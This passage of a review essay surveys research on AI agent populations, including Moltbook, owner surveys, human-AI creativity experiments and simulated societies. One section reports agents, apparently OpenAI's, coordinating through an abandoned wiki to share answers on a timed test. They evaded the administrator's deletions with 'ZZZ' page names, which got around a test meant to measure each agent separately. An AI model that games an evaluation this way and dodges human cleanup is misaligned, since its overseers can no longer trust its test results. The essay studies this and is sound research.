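For questions without a known answer, researchers could plant opposite claims in different groups, with equally strong arguments. If each group comes to agree with whichever claim it received, the agreement only repeats the starting claim. If all the groups reach the same conclusion, they may have weighed the arguments, or the model may have favoured that conclusion from the start. Asking the same model the question in separate sessions, without showing it either claim, would show which explanation is more likely.

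## What agents post on Moltbook, their own social network

In most experiments with populations of agents, a researcher picks the models, writes the prompts and decides which agents interact. On Moltbook, thousands of people make those choices separately, and nobody sets a topic. The site opened in late January 2026 as a close copy of Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, vote and follow each other. People are only supposed to watch. Meta bought the site in March.

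### How an agent comes to post

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works continuously on its owner's computer. Goyal, Pal and colleagues explain in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) that the owner signs an agent up by pointing it to a public instruction file and then claiming it with a post on the social network X. The owner can also write a persona file that sets the agent's identity, interests and writing style. After that, the agent posts on a schedule, and nobody has to approve each message.

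According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw works through a list of recurring tasks every 30 minutes by default. One task is to download Moltbook's current checklist and carry it out. A checklist in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) has the agent fetch the 25 newest posts, find three that interest it, comment, upvote whatever it likes and follow agents it has upvoted several times. After a comment, the site may send back a scrambled arithmetic problem, and an agent that fails ten of these risks suspension.

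When Moltbook rewrites its instructions, the whole population can change behaviour. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the instructions with 40 days of activity, from January 27 to March 9. Limits on how often agents could post took effect at once, and a redesign in early March halved the number of daily posts. Advice such as "stay on topic" had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. Voting wasn't a step during this period, which may be why 97.3 percent of comments received no upvotes. A count of comments or votes therefore partly reflects which actions are on the checklist.

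Moltbook is much quieter now than at its launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to October 6 for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen more than tenfold. Agents still write roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents start posting or commenting each day. Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents, of which only about 185,000 ever posted or commented. According to an investigation by the security company Wiz, about 17,000 people controlled those accounts, an average of 88 each.

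### Subjects, copies and spam

Agents write a lot about being agents. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that language about identity dominated the first three and a half days, along with phrases such as "my human". Some communities discuss philosophy, travel or finance. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the agents that most often link otherwise separate parts of the network. They include a fashion and music magazine, a service that helps agents connect securely, an account that calls itself the King of Moltbook, and several accounts that deal in cryptocurrency.

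Goyal and colleagues compared five communities from Moltbook's first two weeks with Reddit communities of the same name. Agents used "I" 72 percent less often than people did, words for negative emotions 64 percent less often, and "we" about twice as often. In the community for personal confessions, agents used key terms such as "grief" in different contexts from people, but in the one about consciousness their usage was close to people's. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on a lot of philosophy of mind, which would make these posts fluent without making them new.

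More than 80 percent of the links agents share lead to Moltbook's own infrastructure, so links bring in little outside material. Agents can still get outside material from their owners or by searching for it.

Much of the text is copied. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), 79.4 percent of posts were original, but 51.2 percent of comments were exact duplicates. One comment appeared 10,637 times, and 2,043 posts had the title "CLAW Mint". In the sample of 10 million Reddit posts and comments that Lai and colleagues used for comparison, 9.5 percent were exact duplicates. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the share of duplicates depends on sample size, but the gap is large.

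Roughly half of the Moltbook comments that De Marzo and colleagues collected, about 10 million, were on 0.8 percent of the posts. A small number of accounts had flooded these 33,578 threads with mostly repeated comments. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, only 1.1 percent of comments (and 10 percent of posts) are flagged as spam. Averages over all comments therefore depend heavily on how researchers treat spam. De Marzo and colleagues removed the flooded threads, while Zerhoudi and colleagues kept every comment they had retrieved.

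### Whether replies respond to anything

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6 percent of posts had no comments. In 85.6 percent of the threads with comments, none of the comments got a reply, and 91.4 percent of authors never commented on their own threads. When one agent responded to another, the other responded back in 3.3 percent of cases, compared with the 30 to 60 percent that the researchers cite for human communities.

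Some of this flatness comes from small threads. A thread with one comment can't branch, and the median thread had only two commenters. The researchers' program also missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues excluded flooded threads and found that only 13.2 percent of the remaining threads with at least 25 comments were completely flat. But the longest chain of replies in these larger threads was typically three comments, however many agents took part, so a popular post attracts many separate reactions and few long exchanges.

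It is harder to establish whether a comment responds to the post above it. Zerhoudi and colleagues divided the number of different words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. They report an overlap of 0.69 percent in one place and 3.2 percent in another, and conclude that comments are generic. But this measure gives low values even for ordinary replies. If a post contains 100 different words and a comment contains 30, four of which also appear in the post, the overlap is 4/126, or 3.2 percent. Even if all 30 of the comment's words appeared in the post, the overlap would be only 30 percent. To know whether 3.2 percent is low, we would need the same figure for Reddit threads and for comments paired with random posts.

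The researchers also used a model trained on human debates to classify how comments relate to posts. It classified 64.6 percent of cases as having no argumentative connection and just 0.01 percent as disagreement. The first figure overstates how often comments fail to engage with posts, since a question or a similar story can be a good response without supporting or contradicting anything. The near absence of disagreement matters more, because comments can't do much to correct a post's mistakes if agents almost never object to it.

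Votes don't appear to correct them either. A post's length and the presence of links, both crude signs of quality, barely predicted its upvotes. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) also reports that upvotes were far more concentrated than posts in the first 12 days. On a scale from 0 (all accounts have equal shares) to 1 (one account has everything), posts scored 0.601 and upvotes 0.992. Moltbook has the public record that advocates of selection want, but its votes don't appear to select for quality.

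### Three studies of sameness

Researchers have given three seemingly incompatible answers to the question of whether Moltbook's agents are becoming alike.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined roughly the first three weeks of Moltbook. They averaged the embeddings of each day's posts and found that, after the initial rush, the average barely changed from day to day. Individual posts remained far apart in meaning, and new phrases kept replacing old ones. The researchers concluded that the population had settled without becoming uniform.

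They also tested whether agents influence each other. To test the effect of votes, they divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches and checked whether the next batch moved towards the highest-scoring posts and away from the lowest-scoring ones. It moved no more than it did when they shuffled the scores at random. To test the effect of conversation, they compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its later posts came no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

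The test of votes is weak because more than half of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had no upvotes. Agents had no upvotes to learn from on those posts, and the best and worst posts in a batch may often have had the same score. The test of conversation is better, but it would miss the influence of posts that an agent read without commenting on them. Lasting influence also requires memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having none between sessions, whereas De Marzo and colleagues say that agents draw on earlier interactions. Each description is probably true of some agents, since owners set them up differently.

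Goyal and colleagues studied communities instead of individual posts. They trained a program to guess from a text's wording which of the five communities it came from. It was right 60.3 percent of the time on Moltbook and 74.1 percent on Reddit, so Moltbook's communities were harder to tell apart. This was mainly because the same agents wrote in several of them. On Moltbook, 33.8 percent of the agents were active in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5 percent of the Reddit users. When the researchers kept only authors who stuck to one community, accuracy rose to 80.2 percent on Moltbook and hardly changed on Reddit.

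The 33.8 percent seems to conflict with *Agents in the Wild*, which reports that 72.5 percent of agents post in only one submolt. The two studies cover different groups, since Goyal and colleagues counted only agents active in their five communities, and they included comments. These communities also made up a much larger share of early Moltbook than of Reddit, which makes overlap more likely. The five communities may also be unusually coherent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5 percent of Moltbook's communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions.

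Individual agents were easier to recognize from their writing than people were. A program choosing among 50 authors identified the right one 89.6 percent of the time on Moltbook and 45.8 percent on Reddit. An agent that keeps using the same formula is especially easy to recognize, so the higher accuracy on Moltbook isn't evidence of originality.

### What happens to agents over time

Lai and colleagues followed agents for longer, using data from January 27 to June 15. They studied 30,076 agents that posted regularly and had each produced at least ten posts or comments. Most of these agents appeared in only one calendar week, so the trends come from much smaller groups.

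The main comparison with Reddit uses 520 agents that stayed active for at least eight weeks. An agent's posts and comments from the same week were 0.49 apart on average, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user's. Two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. The agents' output was also closer to that of their nearest peers, at 0.32 compared with 0.50 for Reddit users.

These 520 agents were probably more varied than most. The median spread in an agent's first week was only 0.17 among all 30,076 agents, but 0.52 among those with an identifiable owner and at least four weeks of data. The comparison with Reddit also isn't matched by topic, which may explain some of the gap. Reddit users can move between thousands of communities on subjects such as football, cooking and divorce, while agents all write on one site where the most popular subject is agents.

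An agent's spread fell by 0.013 per week over its first four weeks, or about 0.04 in total, which is small next to the gap of 0.30 between agents and people. Most of that gap was there from the beginning. Reddit users showed no such decline. To check that the decline was due to age and not some change on the site, the researchers compared older and younger agents within the same week. The older ones were narrower, by 0.010 per week of age. Of 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65 percent narrowed over their whole record, though the trend was statistically significant for only 13 percent. Seven percent had a statistically significant trend in the other direction.

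There is much less evidence that agents converge on one another. Their distance to their nearest peers fell by 0.0024 per week in the first four weeks, but when the researchers compared agents of different ages in the same week, they couldn't rule out zero decline. Over their whole records, only 45 percent of agents moved closer to their peers. The agents also didn't come to sound more like people. Their output was slightly further from the nearest Reddit posts than other Reddit posts were (0.47 compared with 0.43), and this didn't vary with the agents' age.

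### Why the answers differ

| Study | Period in 2026 | What it compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Launch to mid-February | All posts from different days, and each agent's earlier and later posts | The average is stable, posts stay varied, and agents change little |
| Goyal and colleagues | January 27 to February 9 | The wording of five communities | Communities sound alike, mainly because they share authors |
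| Lai and colleagues | January 27 to June 15 | An agent's output within a week, and the nearest output by other agents | Agents narrow with age, but barely converge |

Most of the disagreement comes from the unit of analysis. Li and colleagues measured variety by averaging over pairs of posts from the whole site. If 10,000 agents are equally active, only one pair in 10,000 has the same author. The average would therefore show great variety even if every agent repeated itself endlessly, as long as the agents repeated different things. When Li and colleagues studied individual agents, they measured how far an agent's average moved between the first and second half of its posts, not how widely its posts spread around that average. The average of an agent that posts about only one subject moves very little, so their finding that agents rarely change fits with Lai and colleagues' finding that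 agents have a narrow range.

The stable daily average is even weaker evidence about variety, since it would stay the same if all the posts gradually converged on it.

Where agents post also affects the comparison between communities. Suppose five agents each write only about a different topic, and all of them post in the same five communities. The communities will look identical, even though the agents have not become more alike. If each agent then keeps to one community, the communities will look very different without any change in the agents themselves.

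The length of the study also matters, because a decline of 0.013 per week is hard to see in three weeks of data, especially while thousands of new agents are arriving. A site can also keep its variety while its members lose theirs, if new members replace the old ones quickly enough. That replacement has nearly stopped on Moltbook, so we might expect the site as a whole to narrow, but it's unclear whether it has. The spread of agents of all ages rose after early April, but the researchers' coverage also fell then to about 60 percent of posts, which may explain the rise.

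All three sets of results are compatible with a site full of agents that are individually narrow, differ from each other, and mostly ignore each other. Kong and colleagues describe a different kind of narrowing, in which a few agents keep reading everything the others write.

### Human-like statistics

De Marzo and colleagues found that attention on Moltbook follows many of the same patterns as attention on human sites. A few posts attract very large discussions, while most get hardly any comments. The number of posts with *k* comments falls roughly in proportion to *k*^(−2.2), so posts with ten times as many comments are about 160 times rarer. The exponent for Reddit is between 1.7 and 1.9. Interest also fades with time much as it does on Twitter. Relative to its size, a ten-hour-old discussion grows about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old discussion.

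One difference from Reddit, where upvotes grow in proportion to comments, is that a Moltbook post with ten times as many comments gets only about six times as many upvotes. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including hidden downvotes and the poster's popularity, but didn't find the cause.

None of these statistics depends on the content of the posts. If every word on Moltbook were replaced with the same word, the counts and times would not change. Simple rules can also produce such patterns. In a model that the economist Herbert Simon analyzed in 1955, each new item either starts a thread, with probability *a*, or joins an existing thread, with a probability proportional to that thread's size. The number of threads of size *k* then falls as *k* to the power −(1 + 1/(1 − *a*)).

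Excluding the flooded threads, posts make up about 30 percent of all posts and comments on Moltbook. Setting *a* to 0.3 gives an exponent of 2.4, not far from the measured 2.2. The real distribution doesn't follow the formula perfectly, and De Marzo and colleagues found that another curve fits its tail better. But the model produces a similar exponent without simulating any reading or writing, so a human-like distribution of attention is not evidence of human-like conversation.

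### Evidence of useful exchange

Some agents on Moltbook try to tell others how to do things. Manik and Wang, cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues, analyzed 39,026 posts and found that about 18 percent contained language meant to prompt an action. This doesn't show that any reader learned from the posts. To test that directly, researchers could give agents a set of tasks before and after they read such posts, and compare them with agents that read ordinary documentation of the same length.

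Lai and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Agents with more distinctive output tended to receive more replies relative to their community's norm (correlation 0.33). In weeks when a community had a larger share of these distinctive agents, the other agents' posts were also more varied, by 0.34 percent for each additional percentage point. This association was positive in all six versions of the analysis but statistically significant in only two, and it could arise because a news event makes everyone's posts more varied at once. In a survey limited to owners of agents that already stood out from their peers, 27 of 51 said that exchanges with other agents often advanced their own agent's ideas.

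The clearest case of agents helping each other comes from DSE Wiki, a German site that was not built for them. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described it in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (September 2026), which Willison discusses in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). The site was about 25 years old and had seen only about ten edits in the previous two decades. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that automated accounts made more than 15,000 edits from May 11. By mid-June, agents taking a timed web research test were leaving answers there for others to use.

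The wiki's administrator took the pages for spam and deleted about 100 a day, while the agents created about 400. When the agents noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order, they began some page names with "ZZZ". About half of the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI, but when the story broke, the company hadn't confirmed that the agents were its own. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within days, volunteers were finding more sites that agents had used in the same way.

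Unlike most agents on Moltbook, these agents shared a task, so one agent's answer could save another time. They also searched the web, which brought in information from outside the group. But the answers were new only to the agents that read them, since people had written the questions and the answers presumably came from existing web pages. The agents had found a way to share work, which also got around a test meant to measure each of them separately.

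Simple copying explains much of how agents on a wiki organized themselves. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) used the wiki's complete public record, which preserves what each agent could see before it wrote. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, so the pages were the group's only memory. Three copying models, each with one adjustable number, reproduced how many agents met on a page, how often parts of their names recurred, and how pages were internally consistent but different from each other. The number of agents per page had the same kind of lopsided distribution as attention on Moltbook, even though the wiki's pages helped agents pass a test and many of Moltbook's busiest threads contained mostly spam.

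## How much of the novelty comes from people

Some of the novelty on Moltbook may come from owners who write their agents' posts. In the site's first days, a security flaw let people post under any agent's name. Researchers have to work out which posts came from people before they can judge what the agents contribute.

### Using timing to separate agents from owners

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to do this from timing, using 91,792 posts from the site's first ten days. Agents checked Moltbook on a schedule, at least four hours apart according to the site's instructions, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. An owner who tells it to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation,

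CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval.

Li classifies authors by the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between their posts, treating those below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as prompted by people. Intervals of 4, 3, 5 and 4 hours give a CoV of about 0.2, while intervals of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same mean but a CoV above 1. Of the 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5 percent were autonomous by this standard, 36.8 percent were prompted, and the rest were unclear. Nearly two thirds of all authors had posted too little to classify.

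Li then looked for the first author to post on each of six themes that had attracted worldwide attention:

| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts |
|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular |
| Crustafarianism, an invented religion about crustaceans | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (CoV of 0.88) |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts |
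| Secret languages | Too few posts |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral stories. But only four of the first authors could be classified. If those four were drawn at random from all classified authors, there would be a 29 percent chance (0.735⁴) that none was autonomous. Li also identified the first authors by keyword search, and the keywords for consciousness included "existence", so the earliest match may be unrelated to the posts that went viral. The phrase "my human" echoes Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

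Li reports better evidence from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist on the site.

### Where the timing method can err

An agent can look irregular without any prompting, because at each check it decides whether to post. If it posts with probability *q* each time, independently of earlier checks, its CoV is √(1 − *q*). The CoV is 0.71 for an agent that posts at half of its checks and 0.95 for one that posts at a tenth. It falls below 0.5 only for agents that post at more than three quarters of their checks.

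A security breach also took the site offline for about 44 hours in early February. An agent that posted 21 times, exactly four hours apart except for one gap of 48 hours, would have a CoV of about 1.5 and so would count as prompted by a person. Li's description of the calculation doesn't mention a correction for the shutdown.

Regular timing doesn't prove independence either, since an owner can schedule prompts or run a script. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in the data. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which Li takes as a sign of coordinated scripts.

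Li uses the shutdown to validate the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But the shutdown raises the CoV only of agents that posted both before and after it, because only their records include the long gap.

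Li's enlarged version, released five days later with 226,938 posts, raises more doubts. It repeats that human-influenced agents returned first, but elsewhere attributes a jump in regular posting after the restart to autonomous agents returning first. In the first version, irregular authors wrote more promotional posts and more often had owners with no followers on X. Neither link was statistically significant in the enlarged version, which used a simpler measure of content. With more data and stricter rules, the autonomous share fell to 15.3 percent and the prompted share rose to 54.8 percent. People were clearly involved in a lot of the activity, but these percentages are too unstable to establish how much.

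Li also found that posts by authors classed as prompted were only slightly more varied than the other group's, with an average distance from one another of 0.991 compared with 0.982. Errors in the classification would make a real difference look smaller, so the small gap doesn't show that prompting hardly matters.

The first version also estimates, from text length, that human influence halves every 0.65 replies. In threads started by prompted authors, the average text length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two levels down. In threads started by autonomous authors, it fell from 113 to 22. Replies are shorter than posts whoever starts the thread, so the estimate doesn't measure how long an owner's idea survives.

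Even a perfect version of the method would show only who triggered a post. An agent can post every four hours without prompting and still get all its subjects from its owner.

### What the owners of varied agents do

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners about how they steer their agents, and surveyed 53. The table splits the surveyed owners into two groups: 35 whose agents' weekly output was more varied than the median agent's, and 18 whose agents' output was less varied. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups didn't really differ.

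| Owner's answer | More varied agents | Less varied agents | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent by its originality, among other things | 68.6% | 38.9% | 0.046 |
| Judges it by accuracy and reliability, among other things | 37.1% | 61.1% | 0.15 |
| Last changed model settings, tools or information sources | 39.4% | 5.9% | 0.018 |
| Last changed the agent's memory or stored context | 18.2% | 47.1% | 0.047 |
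| Makes changes at least weekly | 68.6% | 61.1% | 0.76 |

The third and fourth rows cover only the 50 owners who had made a change. Owners of more varied agents didn't clearly intervene more often, but they tended to change different things.

In the interviews, the owner of one of the most varied agents said he had discussed books and personal subjects with it at length and avoided giving it a narrow task. Another owner had started his agent on food affordability, noticed that it always responded to the same kind of post, and widened its subject to include finance. Owners of less varied agents noticed repetition too, but it bothered them less. One mainly wanted his agent to earn upvotes.

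Broad material didn't necessarily make an agent distinctive. Two agents in the top 2 percent for variety ranked only slightly above the middle for distance from other agents. The agents that stood out had more unusual sources, such as one owner's interest in slug biology.

When a community has more distinctive agents, the other agents' writing tends to be slightly more varied. In a typical community, the share of distinctive agents moves between 2.5 and 6.0 percent from week to week. An increase from the bottom to the top of that range corresponds to about 1.2 percent more variety in what the other agents write.

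### Do owners cause the variety?

The survey is too small to settle this. In one group, 24 of 35 owners valued originality, compared with 7 of 18 in the other. If one more of those 18 had chosen originality, the difference would no longer be statistically significant. For changing models, tools or sources, the counts were 13 of 33 and 1 of 17. Lai and colleagues call these results exploratory. They compared many answers, so one or two of the differences could easily be due to chance.

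The owners also selected themselves. The researchers invited 285 people and got 53 valid responses, probably from those who care most about their agents. All 11 interviewees were men, and eight had a background in technology. The survey left out agents that didn't stand out from their peers, so it can't show what those agents' owners do.

Choosing agents by their measured novelty also makes it harder to tell whether their owners caused it. The novelty could come from the model an agent runs on, and owners may have come to value originality because their agents kept surprising them. The researchers also told several owners that their agents' distinctive output had attracted attention, which may have prompted those owners to talk about originality. Luck doesn't explain the high rankings, since agents that ranked as highly novel in half of their weeks generally stayed in the top quarter in the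 other half.

Some changes raise the score automatically. If an owner switches an agent from food prices to finance midweek, its posts that week will be further apart, even if none contains a new idea. To find out whether owners cause the variety, researchers would have to randomly assign owners either to add new material or to leave their agents alone.

### Stories in mixed networks

Laboratory experiments avoid self-selection because the researchers decide where people take part. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues had 879 people and agents running on GPT-4o rewrite stories in five-by-five grids. Every grid began with the same story, in which a man called John can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. Over 25 rounds, contributors chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Other people then rated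 the stories' creativity from 1 to 5.

| Network | Average creativity | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 3.57 | 0.880 |
| People only | 2.48 | 0.823 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | 0.860 |

The AI-only networks had the highest average creativity and diversity, and their creativity ratings rose during the experiment. But their diversity fell by 0.034 while that of the mixed networks rose by 0.098, so the mixed networks ended with the most diverse stories. The AI-only networks converged on themes such as space and dreams, while the human-only networks still had John, the cat and the keys in their stories at the end.

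The mixed networks' lead may partly be arithmetic. Suppose people's stories are 0.80 apart on average, agents' stories are 0.85 apart, and a person's story is 0.95 from an agent's. A pool with equal numbers of both has an average distance of

¼ × 0.80 + ¼ × 0.85 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.89,

which is higher than for either group alone, even if people and agents never read each other's stories.

A larger follow-up by the same group, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), found an effect that pooling can't explain. People in mixed networks wrote much more diverse stories than people who interacted only with other people. This time the mixed networks combined high creativity with the highest diversity. Networks of GPT and Claude without any people had part of the same benefit.

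### Searching for a hidden word

A game with a right answer shows more clearly what people add. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to guess a hidden word such as "satellite". After each guess they received a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word, which itself scored about 202. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess so far as a hint.

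| Group | Average best score |
|---|---|
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |

Groups of people scored between the mixed groups and the Gemini-only groups, and caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds.

In 99 percent of rounds, the Gemini-only groups mostly guessed words close to the hint, even when a low score showed that the hint was poor. People were more likely to abandon a bad hint. Neither the full history of guesses nor written advice from earlier players significantly improved the agents' scores. A higher temperature made their guesses somewhat more varied but no better.

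The AI-only groups got stuck even though every guess received a score that no agent had written. This counts against the view that agents get stuck because they receive nothing from outside. The people knew no more about the hidden word than the agents did, so they helped by searching differently. Adding a second model to Gemini produced about a third of the gain from adding people. Both models are well behind today's best, which may explore more widely.

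### One human stage at a time

If people help by taking a different approach, it should matter when they get involved. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides story writing into planning, drafting and two rounds of reviewing and revising. In each of four versions, people did one type of work and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. The paper measures diversity as the average distance between a story and those that other chains of contributors wrote from the same prompt.

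| Work done by people | Diversity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Drafting | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |
| All of it | 0.53 |

(The first and last rows are averages over the draft and both revisions, while the other rows are for final versions only.)

Independent readers again preferred the AI's work, giving all-AI stories an average creativity rating of 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for all-human stories. Readers judged stories one at a time, so they had little chance to notice how alike the AI's stories were. For example, two separate AI chains both produced stories about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

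A human plan gave the AI a different story to tell, and most of the added diversity remained after the later stages. The AI's revisions removed more of the diversity that came from a human draft. Human revisers added the most diversity, perhaps because no AI edited the text after them. Their stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four versions, at 4.54, but the differences in creativity among the versions weren't statistically significant. Human reviewers added almost no diversity, and the AI often ignored their advice.

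People were more varied than the AI with the writing prompts but less varied in the grids, probably because the grids gave everyone a finished story, which people tended to preserve, while the prompts left them free to invent one. Different people planned the different human stories, while one model planned all the AI's stories, so some of the added diversity may come from having several planners rather than from the planners being human. Using several different models might provide some of it too.

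### Source, selector or replaceable input

Overall, the experiments suggest that people matter more for setting directions than for choosing among results. The clearest evidence comes from *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. In the study, GPT-5 wrote code to reproduce a picture of an animal. In each of 15 rounds, a selector kept the better of the last two versions and an instructor said what to change.

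When people both wrote the instructions and selected the pictures, the pictures improved by up to 23 percent in other people's ratings, but they got worse when GPT-5 did both. Removing the selection step lowered the final ratings of the human-led pictures. But Youngblood and colleagues note in their review that replacing the human selector with an AI did not lower the ratings as long as a person still wrote the instructions.

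Human judgment may still be needed for other tasks. Choosing between two pictures with the original in view is much easier than deciding which research question deserves a year of work. The picture task also rewarded accurate copying, so we can learn little from it about new ideas.

Extra facts don't explain why people succeeded in these experiments, because the instructors saw the same picture as GPT-5 and the players in the word game had the same hints as Gemini. Owners on Moltbook, by contrast, can supply facts and experiences that their agents lack. A database could provide some of this material, and a sensor could provide new measurements. But an owner who notices that an agent is stuck also decides what it needs next. None of these studies compares a person with a database or sensor, so we don't know how much of the human contribution either could replace.

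The experiment on overdue library books proposed earlier could separate these roles if its groups of agents received a wider range of inputs:

| Input | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How the agents do alone |
| Random passages from a large collection | Stored outside information |
| The library's latest loan and return figures | Fresh outside information |
| Passages that a person chooses after reading the discussion | Human selection |
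| Passages that an AI model chooses in the same way | Whether the selector has to be a person |
| Messages that a person writes after reading the discussion | People as a source |
| The same messages, sent to a different group | Whether the messages have to respond to the discussion |

All inputs should be equally long, and a model should rewrite them in a single style. The measure would again be the number of distinct, sensible ideas, excluding any already in the input so that the agents don't get credit for what a person or a document told them.

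If random passages or loan figures help as much as people's messages, a database or sensor could replace people in this task. If passages chosen by a person work better than both random and model-chosen passages, people contribute by selecting them. If people's messages work best, the last row shows why. Messages that help a different group just as much could be stored and reused, because their value comes from the knowledge they contain. If they help only the group they were written for, they are valuable because someone was following the discussion.

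## Whether simulated societies build on their own inventions

A population of agents could keep producing new things without human input if later agents improved on what earlier ones had made. Human societies do this, and the process is called the ratchet effect. Simulated societies are a good place to look for it because researchers can record everything the agents make.

### What the first simulated towns measured

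In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated a town of 25 characters and gave one of them, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, the researchers asked every character about the party. Twelve others had heard of it, none of whom had hallucinated the information, and five attended.

This count measures diffusion, the spread of something through a population. A false rumour or an old joke that spread as far would produce the same count. Even if all 24 other characters had heard about the party, they would only have passed on the researchers' idea. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the town's interactions semi-autonomous because user input influenced them.

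Project Sid, a 2024 study by the company Altera, put large populations of agents into the video game Minecraft for four hours. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) credit it with showing that agents take on specialized roles, manage resources together and spread cultural norms such as religion. The spread of a religion is also diffusion, and it would be evidence of invention only if the agents had come up with the religion themselves or if converts had added to it.

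### What accumulation requires

*TerraLingua* takes three requirements from studies of human culture: agents have to pass things on faithfully, keep the changes that help, and then improve the result again. On the library forum, an agent might find that more borrowers complete the stamp card if it has five stamps instead of ten. The forum has built on its own invention if later agents keep the five stamps and one of them adapts the shorter card for school classes, but not if they just copy the original card into 50 new posts.

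Agents have difficulty passing on what they learn faithfully. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to work out. A single agent played eight lives of a game and remembered all of them. In a chain, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters, enough to state all the rules. After eight lives, the chains had progressed about as far as the single agent did in 2.5 to 4.1 lives, depending on the model.

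For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, the chain averaged 1.65 out of 5 in its last four lives. Asking for better notes hardly helped, but the average rose to 3.47 when the writer of each note could also read the full record of earlier lives. Agents that received the full record instead of a note averaged 4.29, about the same as the single agent's 4.24.

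We can see roughly why the notes stop improving. In this model's chains, a correct fact was still correct in the next note 89 percent of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14 percent of the time. If *x* is the share of facts that a note gets right, and we count wrong facts as missing, the next note's share is about

0.89*x* + 0.14(1 − *x*).

The value of *x* stops changing at 0.14/0.25 = 0.56, when the chain loses facts as fast as it adds them. The notes actually levelled off at about 0.50. A society that keeps its original records should therefore do better than one that keeps only the latest summary.

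### A world where agents die and their writing remains

TerraLingua, released in March 2026, has the features needed to meet all three requirements. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, each with 50 units of energy and at most 100 turns to live. Each turn uses one unit. Agents can eat food, give energy to neighbours or steal it, and use 50 units to produce a child that inherits a slightly altered copy of their personality traits.

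Agents can also write artifacts, which are texts of up to 500 tokens that stay on the grid or travel with an agent. Other agents who reach an artifact can read, rewrite or destroy it. An agent's private memory is only a short summary that it rewrites every turn, so agents have to preserve knowledge in artifacts or pass it on in messages to neighbours. A run lasts up to 3,000 turns, or 30 full lifetimes. All the agents use the same fairly small open model, a version of DeepSeek-R1.

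The researchers ran a core version and seven variants, five times each. In the core version, food is scarce, artifacts are free, and agents see only the latest turn and may choose their own goals. The complexity score in the table combines four measures of the artifacts' language. (A dash marks a value that appears only in a chart.)

| Version | Average run, in turns | Artifacts per agent | Longest line of descent | Complexity score |
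|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 | 0.68 |
| Agents see their last 20 turns | 755 | 2.84 | 200 | – |
| Instructions contain only the world's rules | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 | – |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.62 | – | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 turns | 419 | 3.70 | 102 | 0.63 |
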